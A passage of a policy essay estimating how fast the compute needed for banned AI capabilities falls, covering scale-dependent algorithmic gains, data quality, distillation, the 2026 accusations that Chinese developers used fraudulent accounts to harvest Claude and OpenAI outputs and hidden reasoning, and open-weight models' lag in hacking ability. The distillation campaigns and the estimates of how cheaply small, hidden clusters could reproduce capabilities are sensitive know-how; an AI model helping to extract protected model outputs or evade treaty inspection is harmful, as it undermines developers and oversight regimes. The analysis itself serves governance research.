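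The comparison also included the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before Transformers appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer compares the tokens in a passage with one another. If the separate reductions in compute are multiplied together, including the one from replacing LSTMs, the modern Transformer would be expected to need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to swapping engines between cars. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved.

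Some changes are hard to test on such small models, so the estimates for them come from other studies. These are a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. All the gains together come to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A gain that grows with compute

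The next experiment trained LSTMs and Transformers at a dozen or more sizes each, from 1.6 million to at most 29 million parameters. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. For both designs, the reducible loss (the part above a floor of 1.9 that no amount of scaling removes) fell as a power of the training compute C:

old method: reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

new method: reducible loss = B × C^(−β)

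For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For the modern Transformer, B is 86.2 and β is 0.093. Because β is larger than α, the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

Suppose the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, and the new method needs C′ to reach the same loss. Then

B × C′^(−β) = A × C^(−α)

and solving for C′ gives

C′ = (B/A)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The compute efficiency gain is the ratio of the two:

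gain = C / C′ = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is greater than α, the gain grows with C. Here 1 − α/β is 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the compute the LSTM needs.

The measured gains fit the formula. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. The LSTM needs about a hundred times more compute to reach the lower loss, and 100^0.28 is 3.6, so the formula predicts a gain there of 7.9 × 3.6, or about 28.

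The table below applies the fitted curves to larger runs. The published coefficients are rounded, so the figures are approximate, and every row after the first extrapolates beyond the LSTM experiments.

| Compute needed with an LSTM (FLOP) | Gain | Compute needed with a modern Transformer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10²⁰ | 94 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10²² | 340 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |
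| 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 8 × 10²⁰ |

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. Under the rules OpenAI published in 2020, known as Kaplan scaling after their first author, a developer with ten times more compute would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. Under the Chinchilla rules, which DeepMind published in 2022, the same developer would use 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. The two sets of rules do about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the compute budget for 2023, the Chinchilla rules reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The formula Gundlach and colleagues use gives a reduction by a factor of more than 40 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

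At the 2023 budget, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and all the innovations with a constant gain 2.6. Multiplied together, they give a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year. Because the gains multiply, we can compare their shares using logarithms. By that measure, the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger. Better data or untested innovations might explain the gap, or the extrapolation might be wrong.

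### Consequences for a ban

A scale-dependent innovation reduces the compute needed for a capability that only the largest developers could build by a larger factor than it does for a modest one. With the exponents above, the new requirement is proportional to C^0.72, so a capability that used to need a million times more compute than another would now need only about 20,000 times more. A regulator who estimated *a* from experiments on small models would therefore expect the more demanding capability to stay out of reach for longer than it will.

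The savings shrink as the compute requirement falls. Suppose a future innovation has the same pair of exponents and would cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor of 100 if that capability required 10²⁵ FLOP. If other improvements have already lowered the requirement to 10²³ FLOP, the same innovation cuts it by only a factor of 28. So the compute needed for a banned capability might fall quickly at first and more slowly later, even if researchers kept finding equally good ideas.

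Scale dependence also makes past rates harder to interpret. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the standard method would record a further tenfold gain, or about 40% a year, even though nobody had improved the algorithms in that time. Byrnes thinks the 2024 paper's halving time of about eight months is mostly an artefact of this kind.

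In a similar example, Gundlach and colleagues calculate the rate of progress twice for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all compared with ordinary Transformers, because the advantage over those is always a factor of 2.

If growing budgets produced much of the measured progress, progress should slow when a treaty freezes those budgets. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the effect using the first version of the Gundlach paper. With compute growing at its historical rate, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that slower progress came from the switch to Transformers. Forethought concludes that a fixed cap on training runs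 would work better than people have assumed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, justifies the research restrictions in its draft treaty partly by a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed. A freeze might also slow the discovery of new methods, since a scale-dependent method can look unremarkable in a small experiment.

This is only partly reassuring, because the artefact affects estimates that fit one formula to models of every size, as the 2024 paper did, but not a trend line through the models that set records for reaching a fixed score with the least compute. Once everyone uses Transformers, training bigger ones does nothing to reduce the compute needed for a score someone has already reached. Nearly all the models in Scher's data were Transformers trained from 2023 onwards, so the fall Scher measured must have a cause other than a delayed benefit of abandoning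 LSTMs.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM runs stopped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the headline figures are for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and adds that the scale dependence might itself change with scale. GPT-4 is even further from the LSTM runs, and probably used more than 700 times the paper's 2023 compute budget.

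A small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimate when it is extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, while holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP at their measured values. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper had put the total above 20,000, though for a larger compute budget. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant they tried. I think there is fairly good evidence that the gains from these two changes grow with compute, but poor evidence about how large they get.

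The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might have made the LSTM's curve steeper, which would shrink the gain at large scale.

Other evidence suggests that the paper understates how much the gains depend on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts designs as worth a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two later studies that each found the advantage grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely, with one putting it at a factor of 7 for a run of 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 for a run of only 10²⁰ FLOP.

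The experiments also leave out post-training and cover innovations only through 2023. Since then, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Forethought expects large training runs to gain more from this too, because a model must sometimes solve a problem before training can reward it for doing so, and small models often never do. Nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute, so this remains a guess. It matters for a ban because the abilities that worry governments most, such as breaking into computer networks, probably depend heavily on this stage of training.

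### Better data as a rival explanation

If recent Transformers need far less compute than those of 2023 and their design has changed little, better training data is a likely explanation. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that better data accounts for a large part of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Millidge's example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from two years earlier but performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from barely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, similar to what the benchmarks test.

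Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence beyond experience in the field, but spending on data fits the argument. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, most of it apparently from the big AI developers. Ho, in the review for Epoch AI, thinks data and scale dependence both matter but isn't sure that the numbers support either explanation. Capabilities improved a lot during 2025 although training compute grew little, which favours data because a gain that depends on larger runs cannot explain that improvement.

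Patel and Han (2026) tested this argument in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They collected published model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and public text datasets from the same years, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on the whole web and uses a trained filter to select pages likely to improve a model. Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

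Over six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest data and recipe together reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. Here too the separate gains do not fully multiply, since 12.0 × 3.7 is about 44.

The gain from data filtering might not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the developer must repeat it many times. If so, data filtering helps small training runs most, unlike Transformers, which help large runs most. This is worse for a ban, because small runs are the ones that inspectors miss. However, the gain does not seem to vanish quickly with scale. Gundlach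 and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the best one still reportedly gave a tenfold gain over older ones.

The data explanation also suggests that progress will be slower on some banned abilities. Hardly anyone would openly prepare a dataset for designing pathogens, especially under a ban, so a violator might have to produce it alone. This obstacle doesn't apply to abilities with a large legitimate market, such as finding security holes, because companies will keep producing data for them.

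### Reproducing GPT-2

The fall in cost can be measured directly for one small model, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour per chip. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a public project by one of OpenAI's founding members, trains a model to beat GPT-2's score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, and keeps a table of record times. In late January 2026 the record was 3.04 hours on eight H100s, at a cost of about $73. By 4 March it was 2.02 hours, at about $48.

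The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 900 in seven years:

(43,000 / 48)^(1/7) ≈ 2.6 a year

This includes cheaper hardware, so it corresponds to a × h in the cost formula. Using the long-run value of 1.32 for h, a is about 2.

Byrnes offers a rough breakdown of the January result, a 600-fold fall in cost. Cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5, and better data for 8. Byrnes stresses that this is only a plausibility check, but the record table supports a large role for data. Two engineering changes in February together cut the time by 9%, and switching to a different dataset in March cut it by another 27%.

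Getting more work out of each chip, the third item in that breakdown, cannot reduce costs forever, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. It also invites double counting. When a company buys faster chips, its engineers often have to work hard just to keep them as busy as the old ones. If the company counts that work as algorithmic progress, and an analyst then multiplies by the improvement in the chips, the same gain enters the cost formula twice. Byrnes suspects that this inflates the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the gain from algorithms at a factor of about 4 a year. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models, while Amodei has a great deal.

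A second public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, gives a similar rate. Competitors train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible, on fixed data. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, estimates from the contest's records that the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2 with better data included. The gains were slightly larger for small models than for bigger ones, and some of the tricks probably work only on small models. Gundlach is less convinced than Millidge that the data improved so much. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, so part of the apparent gain from data may come from using more text and repeating it less.

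The small-scale evidence suggests that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.2 a year, far below the factor of 10 that seems the best working figure for general ability. The two figures are compatible because GPT-2's score is an easy target that involves no post-training, and at this size a developer gets little from methods whose benefits depend on scale. But the slower rate offers a regulator little reassurance. The *nanochat* run uses about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Scher's undetectable eight-chip cluster could perform up to about 6,000 times as many operations in a year. If the compute needed for a banned capability keeps falling quickly until it nears the size of these experiments, a hidden cluster will be able to produce that capability long before the fall slows.

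## How training methods and abilities pass to other developers

The cost formula assumes that every developer gets each improvement as soon as anyone has it. But someone with a hidden cluster gains nothing from a better training method if it never leaves the company that invented it. How fast a ban weakens therefore depends on how methods and abilities reach people who did not pay to develop them.

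Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with little compute keep pace with the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Such companies can invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubts that these approaches together make up for a tenfold disadvantage, partly because the leaders can copy too.

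A ban on possessing a capability can fail even if less advanced developers never catch up with the leaders. They only have to reach a fixed level of capability, and a published method brings them closer to it even if it helps every developer equally.

### Papers, code and data

Some innovations can be described in a few lines. Anyone who read DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper could divide compute better between model size and text in their next training run, without further help from DeepMind. Most published recipes are less complete. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot had published two changes to the network's design. It said that these, together with a sparser mixture-of-experts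 design and better training and data recipes, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. But at launch it had not disclosed the training data or methods, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Patel and Han found that better data had saved far more compute than better recipes, so Moonshot may have withheld the more valuable part.

Released code and data leave other developers much less to guess. Code contains the settings, the order of the steps and the small fixes that papers tend to omit. Someone with $48 and no special insight can run Karpathy's *nanochat* and get a model that beats GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Developers who use such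 releases still have to supply the chips and, for a large model, engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. For a banned capability, they probably also have to supply the specialised data.

### Researchers who change employer

Researchers remember what the papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and which settings cause trouble only at large scale. When they change jobs, they take this knowledge with them, but not the compute or the data. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, but many more move the other way, from universities to the big companies. The leading companies also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

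A ban might reverse that flow. If the leading companies had to stop working on a capability, the people who knew most about it would need new jobs, and an employer outside the treaty could try to hire them.

So far, poorer companies have not learned everything they need from papers or recruits. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and they could skip many of those experiments if they knew the results. Even a company that learned a rival's whole method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

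### Rediscovery

Sometimes other developers learn little more than that a capability is possible. DeepMind presented the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 in late 2020, and for months outsiders knew the broad outline of its design but not the detailed architecture, loss functions or training tricks. A small academic team nevertheless built RoseTTAFold, which came close to matching it, and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's paper. On one measure of accuracy from the field's main competition, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

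The academics trained their system for four weeks on 64 V100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2. (Its AlphaFold 2 estimate is 30 times Pilz and his co-authors' figure for AlphaFold, but both are tiny by the standards of language models.) Eight H100s running at 30% of their rated speed could do the same work in a week. The team also had to supply its own ideas and expertise in biology, which are much harder to get than eight chips.

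Once one laboratory has succeeded, others know that the effort will produce results and put substantial money into it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. A ban adopted after a company announces the capability comes too late to prevent it.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company published test scores and charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the training method, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

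Even so, the answers alone were useful to others. By November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

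DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, with open weights and a paper that explained how to train such a model. In outline, the model tries each mathematics or programming problem several times, a computer checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to favour attempts that scored above the group's average. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code.

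Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including its base model, and OpenAI's o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. The tenfold difference is uncertain because the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million is also misleading, because it comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, R1's base model, and leaves out the research before the final run.

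Several other laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. After DeepSeek published R1's weights, other Chinese developers published weights for their own models. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

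### Distillation

DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Originally, the term meant training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Most people now also use the term for training on text the teacher generates, which any customer can collect.

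Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid to develop the abilities that the student learns. A strong model can write worked solutions to the problems that the student needs to learn, whereas an ordinary web page may be wrong, off the subject or missing the steps that led to its conclusion.

An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's 2018 language model BERT. Epoch AI reports in its review of AI software progress that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT could only be made once BERT had been trained, so the two models together took about 103% of BERT's compute.

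In its work on R1, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in all. The results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and a science test, GPQA Diamond, were as follows.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
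| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but on the science questions it scores little above the 25% expected from guessing. Knowledge seems harder to fit into a small model than a method of calculation. If that holds generally, a distilled model that helps with pathogens would need to be larger than one that only solves equations.

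The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter student:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed finish one pass through the data in under three days, for about $860 at the November 2026 rental price. Several passes would cost a few thousand dollars. These figures exclude the cost of producing the examples and of training the base model, which would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Alibaba used the same 18 trillion tokens as for Qwen2.5-72B. So someone with a free open-weight model and access to a capable teacher model can do the remaining work on a cluster that inspectors have no reliable way of finding.

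Epoch AI thinks that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of tasks severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be far larger for a single skill. For the MATH benchmark, distillation cut pre-training compute by a factor of a hundred or more. A possession ban usually covers a narrow ability, so the larger reduction may be the relevant one.

### When there is no stronger model

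Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, gives the student no information about problems the teacher cannot solve. It therefore makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce but does not by itself create a new one. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error.

A teacher model can help with that stage too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and that other models' outputs can supply tens of thousands of practice tasks. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a student model trained this way might become better than its teacher at some things.

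Under a ban that everyone has obeyed from the start, no teacher with the banned capability exists. The cost formula gives a rough idea of the time this buys. If a teacher would have cut the cost by a factor d, a violator without one must wait

ln(d) / ln(a × h)

years for the ordinary fall in cost to make up the difference. With a at 10 and h at 1.49, a fivefold saving is worth about seven months and a hundredfold saving about 20 months. With a at 3, they are worth about 13 months and 37 months.

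The wait could be longer, because part of the measured value of a comes from distillation. The compute needed would probably still fall without distillation, however. Epoch AI points out that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found a very fast decline, although companies often do not say which of their models are distilled.

Permitted models could still teach a new model everything just short of the forbidden capability. A violator who wants a model that can break into networks could use legal models to teach it to program and to find ordinary bugs, and would have to work out only the last step without a teacher. Once one violator succeeded and let others use the resulting model, they would have a teacher for that step too.

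### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Wildeford reports in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns the same month. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

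If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, a guess that Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude would come to 130 billion tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million to 34 billion, and DeepSeek's 150,000 to 1.5 billion. DeepSeek needed 4 billion tokens to distil R1, so the first two collections were large enough to matter. DeepSeek's own collection was smaller than that, though the figure covers only its exchanges with Claude.

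By May the White House had issued a policy memorandum aimed at curbing distillation, according to Fudan University (2026). In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the practice with Chinese regulators, AsiaOne reports. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), accused six Chinese companies of the practice and described it as the core of their development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The technique is common and legal, and American companies routinely distil their own models, but the dispute is about taking another company's outputs without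 permission.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the operation to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link.

### How much of the catching up was distillation

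An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports. All of these people have a stake in the question, as does Anthropic, which says that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models and uses this to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

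The dates weaken some of the stronger claims. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on the output of American models including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. Neither of those two models existed when R1 came out in January 2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The campaign that OpenAI described began in the first week of July 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the campaign had little time to affect that model.

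The advisory also says that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That may well be true, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls such distillation "nothing close to the whole story" in *On Kimi K3*. A preliminary estimate puts K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and the model's size alone might explain much of its performance.

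Distillation has probably let these companies use a few times less compute, and they probably did much of the rest themselves. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips. This seems right for a company trying to match the best general model, but it does little to protect a ban on one narrow ability, as the case that took three days on eight chips shows.

### Whether secrecy slows others down

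Leading laboratories seem to publish less about their best models than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the make-up of its training data, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, hardware, training compute and dataset. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones to itself. Baidu, however, changed its mind and became more open.

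Companies now also hide their models' reasoning. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found student models trained on programming and defensive security tasks did better when given a teacher's exact reasoning than when given summaries. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning because it is often the first sign that an autonomous system is going wrong.

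It is much harder to tell whether secrecy has slowed anyone down, because nobody knows how fast other developers would have moved if the leaders had published everything. The heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI suggests that secrecy raises their costs. But Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the best closed ones by a roughly constant gap, and OpenAI's silence about o1 delayed competitors by months at most.

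A training method also stays secret only until one capable developer publishes it. OpenAI kept its method for training reasoning models secret, but once DeepSeek published a paper on how to train them, other developers no longer had to work it out themselves. Publication helps small groups most, because they can rarely afford the experiments needed to rediscover a method but can easily wait for someone else to describe it.

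## How long a new capability stays with a few developers

Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind closed ones in general ability, so people who wait for someone else to publish a capable model have not had to wait long. Developers keep closed models on their own servers and rent them out through an interface they control.

### General ability

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since 1 January the best open-weight model had, on average, matched the best closed model from four months earlier. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average lag since January 2023 at three months and about 7 points. The gap may have grown slightly, but the 90% interval for the new estimate runs from 7 to 11 points, which includes the old one.

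The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. It beat GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and scored 150.0, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old and scored 153.5. The gap of about two points is well within the margin of error, so Kimi K2.6 probably counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro under the lenient rule, though not under the strict one.

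Even six months may underestimate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public tests. The lag also varies with the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the whole history with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

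### Models that fit on one gaming card

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. In a study of 15 August 2025, Epoch AI compared models that run on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, with the best models of any kind. It used two knowledge tests, the Artificial Analysis index, and a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The small models matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on graduate-level science questions in July 2025, one point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

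Epoch AI has listed no update since. It thinks the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The lag may also be longer for a dangerous ability that depends on a lot of knowledge, as the results of distilling R1 suggest.

### Two measurements for hacking

Among dangerous abilities, researchers have measured the delay best for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. A data analyst with no security training could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

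GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The gap was wider on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack alone. One network imitates a company with about 20 computers, and the full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. The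 networks also have no active defenders, so the results don't show how any of these models would do against a well-guarded company.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 separately and also rated its hacking ability on a par with Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall ability on a par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. So GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking, which is a bad sign for a ban on hacking ability. In its full assessment, though, CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models in hacking.

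Epoch AI's figure is higher, at six to seven months in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It is based on a hacking-only version of Epoch's index, built from about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The best open-weight model on that index in October was Zhipu's next release, GLM-5.3. It scored 160, against 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 171 for the best closed models in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

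Most of the disagreement seems to come from how the two groups count. AISI measured the time between releases, which for GLM-5.2 ran from February to June. Epoch AI's dates fit only if it counted back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been out for nearly two months. Those weights came out in late August, four to six months after GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which is close to AISI's result. The time between releases is the better measure of how quickly one developer reproduces another's ability. A defender can use Epoch AI's count to see how old the best freely available ability is today.

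The tests also differ. Epoch AI's index mixes short tasks with long simulated attacks, and AISI found a larger gap on the long ones. A third study rated tasks by how long they take human professionals. According to a summary on 4o4-ai, it found that GLM-5, a model from February 2026, was 5.7 months behind.

| Comparison | Date | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | October 2025 | General | 3 |
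| Epoch AI, open and closed models | May 2026 | General | 4 (6 under the strict rule) |
| Epoch AI, one gaming card | August 2025 | General | 6 to 12 |
| AISI, unpublished tests | 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | Hacking | Nearly 7 for GLM-5.2 |
| Barry, index of hacking tests | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7, counted back from October |

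### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability. It therefore limited the model to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Competitors still learned from the announcement that such a model was possible.

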